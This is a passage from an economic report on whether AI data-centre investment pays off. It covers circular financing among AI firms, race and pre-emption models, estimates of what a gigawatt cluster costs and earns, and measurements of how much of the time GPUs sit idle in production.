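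Circular stakes are common enough to include in the model. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) reports that other AI firms supplied 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025. By value, 46.4% of the deals between AI firms also involved a supply relationship between investor and target. Firms have ordinary reasons for such deals. An investor may want to secure a scarce input, or may know a customer's business better than an outside lender does.

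These ties can also spread losses. If a lab fails, a supplier that owns part of it loses both a customer and an investment. In Rungcharoenkitkul's analysis, one failure can set off others across the sector, especially when a few firms are at the centre of the network. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a similar loop in the Western build-out, where disappointing demand would tighten financing and force companies to cut capacity.

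The sums in these deals are less firm than the headlines suggest, which weakens any calibration that relies on them. *Memory Scarcity* classifies OpenAI's agreement to buy $300bn of computing from Oracle over five years as a reported contract with undisclosed terms. It treats the widely quoted total of more than $800bn for all the circular deals as a sum of items that vary in firmness, and a letter of intent commits a company to much less than a signed contract does.

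### How much of the market the winners take

The model's most important assumption is that a few winners take most of the revenue. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) went further, calling the race to build the best AI a winner-take-all game with strong network effects. On that view, firms with plenty of cash should build as fast as they can even if revenue lags.

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra counted at least 14 companies competing with frontier models in October 2024, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*. That is only weak evidence against a winner-take-most market, because such a market can have many competitors before one company wins. Whether a lead lasts matters more than the number of competitors. RAND, a research organisation, distinguishes a temporary head start from an early lead that becomes self-reinforcing dominance, which it calls a decisive economic advantage.

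Spending depends on the size of the prize and how it is divided. If the $1,000bn prize in the five-firm contest is split into two prizes of $500bn, and no firm can win both, each firm spends $135bn instead of $160bn. If rivals catch up soon enough to halve the value of a lead, the firms should spend half as much. If customers can switch freely between equally good models, there is almost no prize, and the ordinary supply response determines returns.

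Firms decide how much to spend based on how much they think the prize is worth. The BIS suggests that the race may be driven partly by the perception that a few companies will dominate. If five firms each spend $160bn competing for a prize they expect to be worth $1,000bn, and it turns out to be worth $500bn, they lose an average of $60bn each. Firms can therefore overinvest even if AI markets never become concentrated, as long as enough of them expect concentration.

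A neocloud has a weaker case for racing. Its computing is a close substitute for its competitors', and opening a cluster first doesn't prevent them from opening their own. It earns scarcity rent for a while, but has no lasting gain to offset years of low prices.

### When a rival removes the value of waiting

Waiting is valuable only if the opportunity will still be there later. In Pindyck's factory example, waiting a year beats building now unless there is more than a 22% chance that a rival will take the market in the meantime. For the cluster facing equal odds of flat prices and a 70% yearly fall, the advantage of waiting was so small that a 4% chance of losing the opportunity would make building now the better choice.

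Two firms that both reason this way will each try to move slightly before the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reviews the economic literature on such races. Firms keep moving earlier until the leader does no better than the follower, so the cost of being early uses up the gain from being first. But in work by Helen Weeds that Tan cites, two competing firms may both hold back if the technology is uncertain enough, like marathon runners who pace each other and delay the sprint.

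Pre-emption is a good reason to move early when only one firm can have something, such as a particular site with a grid connection. Even then, it justifies paying early for the site and the power, not for the chips. It is a poor reason to build rental capacity. A rival's new cluster lowers the rental price but doesn't keep others from entering the market, so news that competitors are building is a reason to build less.

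On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. He argued that any surplus infrastructure would still be useful to the company. This is plausible for Alphabet, which can run its own search and video services on spare machines, but a company that only rents out chips has no such services to run.

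In the five-firm contest, a firm that stays out saves $160bn but gives up a one-in-five chance at $1,000bn, so staying out costs it $40bn on average. That makes under-investing the greater risk, though by much less than the $1,000bn prize suggests. A firm that invests still has an 80% chance of losing its $160bn. All five chief executives could truthfully tell shareholders that staying out was the greater risk, but if all five firms invested, four would lose their money. If each firm believed its chance of winning was 30%, their chances would add up to 150%, and they would spend more than even the contest's actual odds justify.

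Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, calls this situation a strategic trap in which heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm. A dominant choice is one that is best whatever the others do, and heavy investment doesn't meet that standard in this contest. If the other four firms already plan to spend $250bn each, the fifth can't expect to profit from spending anything and should stay out. Heavy investment is rational only while rivals' spending leaves enough of the prize to compete for. Evidence from earlier investment booms suggests that firms neglect what their rivals are building, so they may not notice when heavy investment stops being rational.

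### Benefits that builders don't capture

Competition can also leave investment too low. An owner's return on a project includes business taken from rivals, which is not a gain to society, and leaves out benefits that other people get without paying. Competing builders invest too much if the business taken from rivals is worth more than those benefits, and too little if it is worth less.

Suppose a project costs $10bn and earns its owner $12bn, of which $7bn is taken from rivals. If nobody else benefits, society gets $5bn of value for the $10bn spent. If customers and other businesses also gain $8bn, society gets $13bn and the project is worth building. Another $10bn project might earn $9bn without taking anything from rivals and also give other people $6bn. Society would get $15bn, but no company would build it for profit.

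The BIS's net surplus is revenue minus costs, so it leaves out any value customers get above the price they pay. If the efficient level behind the 1.5 figure uses the same measure, the model shows how far spending exceeds what is best for the industry as a whole. In that case, large enough gains to customers could make the extra spending worthwhile for society. The evidence on AI model prices includes an estimate that AI developers invest too little.

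Duplication is the strongest reason to think that society loses too. Several labs may each pay for a large training run to produce models that do nearly the same job. *The AI investment race* cites the standard analysis of this problem, Mankiw and Whinston's *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986). When each entrant must pay a fixed cost and takes much of its business from existing firms, more firms may enter than is good for society, even counting the benefit to customers of lower prices.

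The internet's history is the usual example of benefits that investors failed to capture. A Taipei Times (2026) commentary argues that dotcom overinvestment left behind valuable fibre-optic cables, which later carried broadband, and server capacity that seemed excessive in 2001 but was essential by 2005. Wang and Chen agree that the fibre was eventually useful, but add that the timing and financing were often wrong. Fibre can also sit unused for years until customers arrive. AI chips lose value much faster, so the buildings and power connections are more comparable to fibre.

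VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that AI bubbles can bring real benefits when shareholders finance them, and that policymakers have little reason to worry about investors' losses unless the investment relies on bank credit or increases risk-taking elsewhere. Financing is moving away from the shareholder-funded case. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expect the scale of investment to push firms from operating cash flow towards debt, and the role of private credit to grow rapidly.

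Even if society gains a great deal from more computing, the next cluster may not return its cost, because the company that builds it can't repay its lenders with benefits that go to other people. Those benefits may still be a reason for governments to subsidise computing.

### Harm to people outside the race

Faster AI development may also harm people who neither own nor use a cluster, and a cluster's accounts don't include that harm. Several economists have modelled the most extreme case, a race that raises the risk of a catastrophe affecting everyone.

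Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% probability of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so only the figures under the common rule are results of the model. That rule ignores losses to anyone other than the labs, and a rule that counted them could set a different speed.

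Tan reaches a starker conclusion by assuming that a catastrophe would hit every competitor equally, whichever of them caused it. Each firm then expects the same loss whether it moves first or waits, so a larger possible disaster does not slow the race. In Gan's model, by contrast, a lab can reduce the danger to itself by slowing down, but it still goes too fast because it bears only part of the hazard its speed adds.

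*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, but it raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of a threshold and lowers it on the other.

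## Estimates of what a gigawatt costs and earns

Most published figures for the return on an AI computing cluster come from bottom-up models. The modeller counts the chips in a one-gigawatt site, estimates what each one earns per hour, and compares the total with the cost of building and running the site. Cost estimates differ by a factor of about two, and revenue estimates differ by much more.

### What a gigawatt costs

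Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, puts the cost at $41bn per gigawatt of facility power. He bases this on a 200-megawatt campus, which needs $2.2bn for the data centre itself, $0.4bn for extra power infrastructure and $5.6bn for IT equipment. He assumes that the site draws 1.2 watts for each watt of computing, which leaves 167 megawatts for the IT equipment. That is enough for about 1,170 racks of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips each, so a one-gigawatt site would hold about 420,000 chips.

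Van Nieuwerburgh's $41bn per gigawatt may be lower than the industry's $50bn partly because it counts facility power rather than IT power. Per gigawatt of IT power, his campus costs $49bn. But Huang's $50bn also appears to refer to facility power, and if so, the difference comes from the equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft calculated the $5.6bn equipment cost by assuming that AI hardware took up 70% of the capacity, at $40m per megawatt. If it took up all of the capacity, the total would be $53bn per gigawatt, slightly more than Huang's figure. The September draft keeps the $5.6bn but fills all of the IT capacity with racks, at about $34m per megawatt. The cost per gigawatt therefore depends on how much of the site's power goes to AI chips and what the equipment costs.

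Other sources put the cost of building a gigawatt at anywhere from $21bn to $80bn. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which draws on data from Epoch AI and Nvidia, gives $35–60bn to build and about $1bn a year to run. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* reports estimates of $36bn from analysts at the brokerage Bernstein and $60–80bn from Huang. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives $21–31m per megawatt including chips and servers, or $21–31bn per gigawatt. Huang's high figures don't help his case for fast payback, though they suggest larger sales for Nvidia.

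A cost of $53bn instead of $41bn lengthens the payback period only from 12 months to 16, at Huang's revenue of $40bn a year and before running costs. The time before opening adds a few months. Huang said in October that equipment typically takes four to six months to go from the factory to working in a data centre, according to 赵 in *黄仁勋回应焦点*. The owner pays interest during that time, which comes to about $1bn for five months on $28bn of equipment at 9%.

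### Selling tokens from a gigawatt of chips

The largest revenue estimate for American labs comes from an August 2026 simulation by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, in which a lab makes over $100bn a year in sales from a gigawatt of GB300s. They compared this with $12bn in annual rent, which implies about 457,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour and 8,760 hours a year.

With that many chips, each dollar per chip-hour equals $4bn per gigawatt-year. Huang's $40bn is therefore about $10 per chip-hour, and SemiAnalysis's $100bn is about $25. The illustrative $50bn cluster has to earn $17bn a year, or about $4.25 per chip-hour, to break even over five years. At a rent of $3, the lab's business looks excellent, but that cluster's owner would lose money.

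The simulation starts from more than $1m worth of real coding sessions by AI agents, collected by SemiAnalysis. An agent repeatedly sends the model much of the same material, so the provider stores its earlier processing in a cache and charges less for reading it back. Tokens therefore fall into four kinds, each with its own price: new input, input written to the cache, input read from the cache, and output.

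SemiAnalysis next estimates how many tokens a chip can handle. Its simulator times every operation as a large model runs on the chip, and the simulated response speeds have to match those that customers get from the labs' own services. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the designs of their models secret, so SemiAnalysis assumes a design. It then multiplies the number of each kind of token by its public price and scales the result up to a gigawatt running all year.

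The mix of tokens has a large effect because some kinds take much more computation than others. An investor who writes as Zephyr made a similar calculation for the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which 龙 reports in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. Zephyr assumed that 97% of tokens were cached input, 2% new input and 1% output, and that a chip could read 80,000 new tokens a second or write 16,000. If cached tokens take almost no computation, output takes up about 70% of the chip's time. Doubling output to 2% of tokens would cut the number of tokens the chip handles each second by about two-fifths. Zephyr estimated that the chip earns up to $49 an hour, or about one cent per million tokens.

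SemiAnalysis says it has checked the simulator against a wide range of chips. It sells the detailed results to consulting clients, and also sells subscriptions to its models of data centres, energy and token economics. The $100bn estimate depends on how many tokens a chip can produce, which outsiders can't readily test, though the estimate may still be right.

The assumptions about sales are easier to question. They require the lab to sell every hour of the cluster's time at list price, mostly for work that resembles coding, and to use none of it for training. In *The Inference Payback*, Bajarin (2026) notes that free consumer queries, discounted batch jobs, internal tests and long chains of hidden reasoning also take up capacity. Only some of this use earns enough to help pay for the cluster. Bajarin, whose firm sells a payback model, expects demand to grow but warns that usage can rise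 while payback stays weak.

Tunguz (2026), in *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*, quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel as saying that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50m per megawatt, against computing costs of $10–15m. That is half the simulated revenue but still several times the cost. Microsoft may come closer to keeping the full margin, since it can sell OpenAI's models without paying to train them. But it would still have to find customers for a gigawatt's worth of output.

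### Morgan Stanley's three businesses

The investment bank Morgan Stanley published a more cautious model on 27 July 2026, which its analysts used to support their positive view of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta shares. The bank repeated the results in September. 李 reported them in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?* as returns on invested capital, which is a year's after-tax operating profit divided by the money invested in the business.

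卜's account of the July report, *帐算的过来！大摩：推理时代，生成式AI资本回报率或达25-50%*, gives the inputs. A one-gigawatt cluster holds about 410,000 GB300s, and each handles 2,750 tokens a second when serving a model.

| | Renting out chips | Lab on its own hardware | Lab on rented hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price charged | $8.50 per chip-hour | $1.75 per million tokens | $1.75 per million tokens |
| Share of chip time used for inference | Not applicable | 65% | 65% |
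| Revenue per gigawatt-year | $22.9bn | $30.4bn | $40.5bn |
| Costs, including depreciation or rent | $7.6bn | $7.6bn | $27.9bn |
| Operating profit before tax | $15.3bn | $22.8bn | $12.6bn |
| Reported return | 31% | 46% | 25% |

The first two returns imply about $39bn of capital per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate. The 25% for the lab on rented hardware is profit after tax as a share of revenue, not a return on capital, since the lab owns no cluster. It therefore can't be ranked against the other two figures, although summaries of the report do so.

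The revenue figures are also inconsistent. For the rental business, the bank assumes that customers use the chips 75% of the time. Multiplying out the lab's inputs gives $40.5bn a year, the revenue figure for a lab that rents its hardware. The figure for a lab that owns its hardware, $30.4bn, is almost exactly 75% of that. So the bank seems to have allowed for idle time when the lab owns its chips but not when it rents them. With the same allowance, the renting lab would take in $30.4bn and pay $27.9bn in rent, and its margin before tax would fall from 31% to 8%.

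Idle time and training also explain much of the gap between the revenue estimates of Morgan Stanley ($30.4bn) and SemiAnalysis ($100bn). If the lab in Morgan Stanley's model sold tokens from every chip all year, it would take in $62bn, which closes nearly half the gap. Most of the rest comes from revenue per busy chip-hour, which is about $17 for Morgan Stanley and $25 for SemiAnalysis. Applying Morgan Stanley's allowances for idle time and training to SemiAnalysis's estimate would reduce it to about $49bn, near the highest figure Patel gives for Anthropic.

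The two firms disagree just as much about rent. In Morgan Stanley's estimate, the cluster owner charges $8.50 per chip-hour, nearly three times what the lab pays in SemiAnalysis's estimate. If the owner charged $3 and rented out every chip all year, revenue would be $10.8bn and the after-tax return about 6%. Combining the 31% return for owners with the $12bn rent for labs therefore mixes two different prices for the same chips.

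These returns are all for a single year. With flat prices, the bank's model gives a payback period of 2.2 years. Suppose instead that the rental price falls by 40% a year and the owner rents out the same chips for five years. Before tax, the owner would recover the $39bn in about three years, and the NPV at a 10% discount rate would be about −$3bn.

The bank acknowledged that cloud companies will report lower margins than these for now, because they still run many older chips and ordinary cloud services, and because the model leaves out some staff and research costs. With the lab's inference share at 65%, revenue from paying customers also has to cover the computing time used for training, but not the cost of the researchers who do it. SemiAnalysis's revenue figure doesn't account for that computing time.

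### DeepSeek's ten months

The shortest reported payback is ten months, which DeepSeek gave for its chips in a leaked investor call cited by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. They take the figure as a sign that their own margin estimates are about right.

The best available source is 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which contains a transcript of an investor meeting dated 20 May. The news site took the transcript from a PDF circulating online. Speech-recognition software produced the text and AI tidied it, without marking the speakers. Neither DeepSeek nor its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had confirmed it, and the site had not checked it against a recording. 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service, published a second version, *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, from a record it says it obtained. DeepSeek was raising more than 50bn yuan (about $7.4bn) around that time, so the audience had money to invest.

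In the transcript, Liang uses the ten-month figure as a rule for setting prices. He describes a reasonable profit as buying a batch of equipment on the market and recovering its cost in about ten months, and says DeepSeek prices its models accordingly. He adds that the accounts spread the cost of a server over three or five years. The transcript does not show that any particular batch of chips had paid for itself by its tenth month.

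The rule also covers only equipment. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a one-gigawatt site contains $28bn of equipment, so repaying that in ten months requires earning $34bn a year after running costs. At that rate, repaying the site's full $41bn cost would take nearly 15 months. This is still fast, and Liang said competitors such as Alibaba and Tencent couldn't match it because their costs were probably several times higher. If so, DeepSeek's payback is a poor guide to what an ordinary builder can expect.

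DeepSeek's figures, published on 20 October, look even better. Its V4.1 Flash model brings in $38 per chip-hour at off-peak prices, and one cluster handles 155 trillion tokens a day, according to *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本* (刘, 2026). At that hourly rate and 457,000 chips per gigawatt, a gigawatt would bring in about $152bn a year.

That is more than SemiAnalysis's estimate for far more expensive models. But 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* describes the $38 as theoretical billing, calculated by multiplying public prices by the number of tokens processed. DeepSeek did not fully disclose the hardware, the costs or the share of traffic that customers pay for.

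An earlier disclosure by DeepSeek shows how much this can matter. In early 2025, The Decoder reported, DeepSeek put the cost of running its service at $87,072 a day, based on an average of about 1,814 chips at $2 an hour each. Its theoretical revenue was $562,027 a day, or about $13 per chip-hour. According to Capital Brief, DeepSeek said that actual revenue was "substantially lower" because its website and app were free and developers paid less at off-peak hours. Calculating the $38 figure at off-peak prices accounts for the discount but not for the free use.

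In the May transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. At $38 an hour each, those chips would bring in $6.7bn a year, yet he spoke of $1bn a year as a goal that would cover all the company's costs. The comparison is loose, since the $38 applies to a later model and perhaps to better chips, and DeepSeek uses many of its chips for research. Still, it suggests that the amount billed per busy chip is a poor guide to what a lab earns across all its chips.

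### Which input matters most

In Morgan Stanley's model of a lab with its own hardware, revenue is the product of token price, tokens per second, inference share and utilisation. Halving any one of these cuts the return from 46% to about 15%. Doubling the cost of the cluster cuts it to about 17%, and doubling running costs cuts it to about 42%.

Changes of the same size in cost and revenue therefore matter about equally, but revenue is much less certain. Most cost estimates are between $35bn and $60bn, while revenue estimates range from $12bn for rent to $100bn or more for tokens. The bank tested token prices from $1 to $2.50 per million and inference shares from 50% to 80%, and found returns of 19% to 63%. At $1, the lab that rents its hardware loses money. The owner who rents out chips earns returns of 23% to 39% at prices of $7 to $10 an hour.

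In August, Morgan Stanley found that a Chinese server costs about three times as much as its American equivalent, according to Wind万得's *大摩：中国AI，3年回本* (2026). The return on renting out chips was 13% in China against 31% in America, and payback took 3.1 years against 2.2. Chinese labs also earned a lower return on tokens, at 19.5% against 46.2%, even though the bank assumed that their chips were faster, handling 4,000 tokens a second. Lower prices, a smaller share of inference and more expensive hardware outweighed the extra speed.

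A provider can charge more per token for a larger model, but each chip produces fewer tokens. Software that makes a chip faster raises its revenue only while the price per token holds, and competitors can often adopt the same methods. Liang said that demand for DeepSeek's models barely responds to price at current levels, so halving the price would halve the revenue.

Newer chips put the same pressure on prices. In another Morgan Stanley model, described by 费 in *怎么看待AI大回调，大摩120页研报深度解读*, tokens from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, earn a net margin of about 58%. The margin rises to about 80% and then 90% with the next two generations. The bank concludes that cloud companies could eventually cut token prices by about 75% and keep today's margin. The owner of a Blackwell cluster would lose money after such a cut, because output that sells for $1 today and costs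 42 cents to produce would sell for 25 cents.

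## Measurements of how fully clusters are used

Every estimate of what a gigawatt earns includes an assumption about utilisation. SemiAnalysis's $100bn assumes that a lab sells every hour of the cluster's time, and Morgan Stanley's $30.4bn assumes that it sells about half. Measurements from working clusters ought to show who is closer, but operators and researchers use the word for four different quantities:

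- the share of installed chips that have power and are running
- the share of running chips that the operator has rented out or assigned to a job
- the share of assigned time in which the chips are busy
- the share of its peak arithmetic speed that a busy chip achieves

If 90% of a cluster's chips are running, 80% of those are assigned, and the assigned chips are busy 60% of the time, customers are using 43% of the cluster. At Huang's prices, an owner who earned money only from busy chips would take in $17.3bn in the first year instead of $40bn. Even if prices stayed flat, the illustrative $50bn cluster would then take 3.8 years to pay back and would barely break even over five years.

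Arithmetic speed affects how many tokens a busy chip produces. Revenue models that start from tokens per second already account for it, so multiplying by it separately would count the same loss twice. However, *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), which tested four language models, found that the standard measure of how busy a chip is can be high for reasons that have little to do with useful work.

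### Chips waiting for power

Amazon has been receiving Nvidia GB300 racks before it can switch them on, and some go to warehouses because the data centres they are meant for don't have enough electricity. In internal emails seen by Business Insider, the company expected about $5bn of racks in August 2026 and about $3bn a month after that, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026).

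The sums cover everything Amazon takes early, and the amount sitting idle may be much smaller. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $3bn of equipment fills a site of roughly 110 megawatts, less than 1% of the 13.9 gigawatts that 龙 reports Amazon already has in operation. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice".

According to 卜's summary of a Bloomberg column, AI companies own nearly $350bn of assets that they have not yet brought into service. That figure probably includes unfinished buildings as well as chips. Connected sites can also lose power. Officials at the utility Entergy said they would have to start taking Amazon's Mississippi data centres off the grid at peak times, a warning they gave to Amazon, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*.

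Payback periods leave out this wait. Amazon acknowledges that it pays for land, power, buildings and chips before it can earn anything from them. Interest builds up in the meantime. If prices are falling by 40% a year, leaving the chips in a warehouse for six months also cuts the cluster's first-year revenue by 23%.

### Why serving users leaves chips idle

Demand for AI models rises and falls with the working day. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 278 eight-chip servers at the peak and 226.75 on average in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. A company that bought enough servers for that peak and had no other work for them would leave 18% of them idle on average.

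Requests also arrive in bursts lasting seconds or minutes, and customers expect a quick response. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and one machine handles them one at a time. If the machine is busy 60% of the time, the average request waits 1.5 times as long as it takes to process. At 80% the wait is 4 times as long, and at 95% it is 19 times. AI chips process many requests together, so real waits are shorter, but they also climb steeply as the chips get busier. An operator who promises fast responses therefore has to keep spare capacity, known as headroom.

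Giving each customer or product its own chips leaves more of them idle. If ten services each have enough chips for their own busiest minute, they need more chips in total than a shared pool would, because their busiest minutes rarely coincide. Sharing is difficult because a chip has to load a large model before serving it, and loading can take several minutes.

### How idle working clusters are

The most detailed recent measurement comes from the Chinese payments company Ant Group. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked about 1,000 online services that together held about 4,000 Nvidia H20 chips. Services holding about 3,000 of the chips received no user requests in either of the two weeks studied. Ant kept these services loaded in case it needed to run tests or return to an earlier version.

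The other services had 1,100 chips in an ordinary week, and those chips were idle 47.8% of the time, not counting the first minute of each gap between requests. Half of the idle spells lasted about a minute or less, but spells of more than an hour made up most of the idle time. Shi and colleagues chose services that received at most one request every 20 seconds on a reference day, so these figures cover only the quietest part of Ant's business.

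*Valve*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues, engineers at Tencent and Peking University, gives a less selective figure. It describes their software for running batch jobs, which can wait, whenever a chip has no user request to handle. On about 8,050 chips in production, batch jobs ran for an average of 34.6% of the time over one week, so user requests can have kept the chips busy for at most about 65% of the time.

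Assigned chips may also sit idle because their job never starts. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) examines 40 million job records that Alibaba released in 2026. In 52.7% of them, the job received its chips but never became ready to run. This figure counts a job that fails within a minute the same as one that runs for a month, so it doesn't measure how much chip time was wasted. In a replay of the records that weighted each job by the number of chips it requested, the jobs that never started held 44% of the cluster. Giving priority to the jobs most likely to start cut this to 27%.

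Zhang and Liao also cite an earlier study of why some of Alibaba's chips stay unassigned. The chips may be scattered across machines, lack matching ordinary processors, be too far apart on the network or be held by a user who reserved more than necessary. An operator can therefore have free chips while customers wait.

Several much lower figures are poor evidence of how fully large AI clusters are used. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, surveyed more than 23,000 company clusters and found average use of 5%. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that half of all jobs on a 319-chip university cluster, monitored for several months, used on average less than 5% of their chips' processing capacity. Students and researchers often reserve a whole chip for a small experiment. *ROSE* (2026) reports average use of 18.9% in a test that replayed a day of production requests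 using a small model on eight chips. Average use would have been higher on fewer chips.

Memory use is a poor measure of how much of the time chips are working. *Harvest* (2026) cites two weeks of data from a large cloud company's inference cluster, where average memory use was 43%. A model takes up memory whether or not anyone is using it, so a chip with 43% of its memory in use can be completely idle.

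The Tencent figure is the best guide to how fully a busy commercial service uses its chips, and it is close to the 60% in the example above. But Tencent's 8,050 chips are about 2% of the number in a gigawatt cluster. A frontier lab with more customers than it can serve may keep its chips much busier, especially if it makes customers wait.

### Long requests crowd out short ones

Even busy chips may serve fewer customers than they could. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues studied this loss at Microsoft in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (November 2026). A chip answers a batch of requests at once, and the cost of running it is spread across the batch. A request with a long input, such as an entire code repository, takes up memory that could have held many short requests, so the batch is smaller.

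Long requests also delay the requests queued behind them. During a peak hour, with requests going to each server in turn, the median wait for a first token was 5.9 times what it would have been without queueing, and the 95th-percentile wait was 53 times. The usual remedy is to add servers until the slowest responses improve. St. Amant and colleagues argue that this wastes money on AI services, because the extra servers help only a few requests, much of the fleet stays underused, and the company can still take the delays as a sign that it should buy more.

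They sorted requests by length instead and sent short, medium and long ones to separate groups of servers, a practice they call isolation. Batches on the short-request servers averaged 14 times the size of those on the long-request servers. With isolation, the same traffic needed about half as many chips. Long requests made up less than 9% of the traffic but used more than 60% of the chips, so each cost about 26 times as much to serve as a short one.

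That difference makes it hard to forecast how much hardware a company needs. By their calculation, 10% more traffic would need 2.75% more hardware if all the new requests were short, but 71.5% more if they were all long. A company that added 10% more hardware could end up with idle chips or a severe shortage.

The production data cover one peak hour in one region, and costs appear only as ratios. These figures don't show how busy Microsoft's chips were, how much revenue they generated or what happened at night. Sorting requests into groups also requires plenty of traffic. If the groups are too narrow, servers sit idle waiting for enough similar requests, which brings back the problem at Ant.

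If other companies can repeat the result, it helps the owners of existing clusters more than the case for building new ones. A company that can serve the same customers with half the chips can put off buying its next cluster, and if its competitors do the same, prices are likely to fall.

### Who pays for idle chips

The owner's loss from idle time depends on how customers pay. The table compares three ways of charging for the cluster that is 90% running, 80% assigned and 60% busy. It uses the costs and five-year life from the earlier examples and a price of $40m per megawatt-year. As before, the owner shuts the cluster down early if revenue drops below running costs.

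| What customers pay for | Share of capacity that earns | First-year revenue | Payback, flat prices | NPV, flat prices | NPV, prices falling 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every running chip, for a fixed fee | 90% | $36.0bn | 1.6 years | +$71bn | +$3bn |
| Chips assigned to them, by the hour | 72% | $28.8bn | 2.0 years | +$44bn | −$10bn |
| Tokens, so only busy time earns | 43% | $17.3bn | 3.8 years | About $0 | −$31bn |

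With a fixed fee, the tenant pays for chips it hasn't assigned and for assigned chips that are idle. The owner can therefore truthfully report a fast payback on a cluster that is idle more than half the time. But owners accept a lower price in exchange for a long commitment. Cape Fear Advisors found that five-year contracts pay less than half of Huang's $40bn, so an owner who signs one gives up about as much revenue as the token seller in the table loses to idleness.

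The tenant pays for idle time only until the contract ends, or earlier if it has the right to leave. A lab that has paid for a whole cluster and used 43% of it has good reason to rent a smaller one next time. The owner then bears the cost of idle time, and by then the chips are several years old.

Cloud companies can also take on the cost of idle chips themselves. Ant's new system charges customers only while their service holds chips, and suspends the service when requests stop. The customer saves money, but Ant has to find other work for the chips.

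### Filling the spare hours

Labs can fill some of this idle time with training and research. DeepSeek moves servers to this work at night. Tencent ran batch jobs even in the gaps between requests, and users' wait for a first token rose by less than 5%.

But chips do less work in a spare hour than in an ordinary one. The batch jobs filled 34.6% of the time on Tencent's 8,050 chips, equivalent to about 2,800 chips working full time, but did only as much work as 2,170 dedicated chips, a little under four-fifths of the normal output per hour. Work on spare chips has to give way whenever users return, and a job that needs several chips at once can't run well if they fall idle at different times.

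The gaps also suit some kinds of work better than others. On the Ant chips, users would interrupt a borrowed chip about 99 times a day. Shi and colleagues calculate that other jobs could use up to 38% of the chips' time if a sleeping model can wake in five seconds, but less than 8% if it takes four minutes, as an ordinary restart does, even with the best settings for each service. Batch jobs can tolerate these interruptions, as can the part of training in which a model makes many separate attempts at a task, but a large training run can't because it needs thousands of chips working in step for weeks.

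Such a run needs its own cluster, which has a different kind of idle time. When one chip fails, the others usually have to stop and restart from the last saved copy. If a run failed three times a day and lost an hour each time, it would waste 12.5% of its chip time.

The revenue from spare hours depends on the work that fills them. Sellers often have to cut prices to fill them, as DeepSeek did with its night-time discounts. Suppose the token seller in the table fills every idle hour on its assigned chips with batch work at half price, and that each hour produces 78% of the normal output. Its first-year revenue would rise from $17.3bn to $21.8bn, still little more than half of Huang's figure.

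Training earns nothing directly, but a lab short of computing saves rent by training on chips it already has instead of renting more. This is also a reason to build less. Tencent, for example, doesn't need to buy more chips for its 2,170 chips' worth of batch work.

### What full clusters say about the next one

Computing capacity with electricity to run it is scarce now. 龙 reports that an index of short-term rents for Nvidia's B200 chip stood at $6.01 an hour in October 2026, up 40% from January and close to its record. According to RBN Energy, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would not be able to meet all its demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027.

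This is good evidence about demand for the capacity that exists now, but a cluster begun today will open alongside everything else under construction, including sites for the racks now in warehouses. Those racks don't lower today's rents because they have no power yet, but they will compete with the new cluster later. 龙 cites an estimate that Amazon has 44 gigawatts of data centres in development, which would raise its capacity to about 4.2 times the present 13.9 gigawatts. Customers would need about two years to fill all of that if demand doubles every year, and more than five if it grows by 30% a year.

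Many of those projects may open late or not at all. Amazon's own forecasts have so far put the end of the shortage too early. The executive in charge of AWS's infrastructure told Jassy in 2023 that AWS's capacity shortage would end before 2027, but the company now expects demand to exceed capacity in 2027 as well.

New clusters could fill up and still fail to recover their cost. An owner with idle chips can cut the price until someone takes them, which makes sense as long as the price covers running costs. In the example, running costs are $4bn a year, but the cluster needs revenue of $17bn a year to recover its cost.

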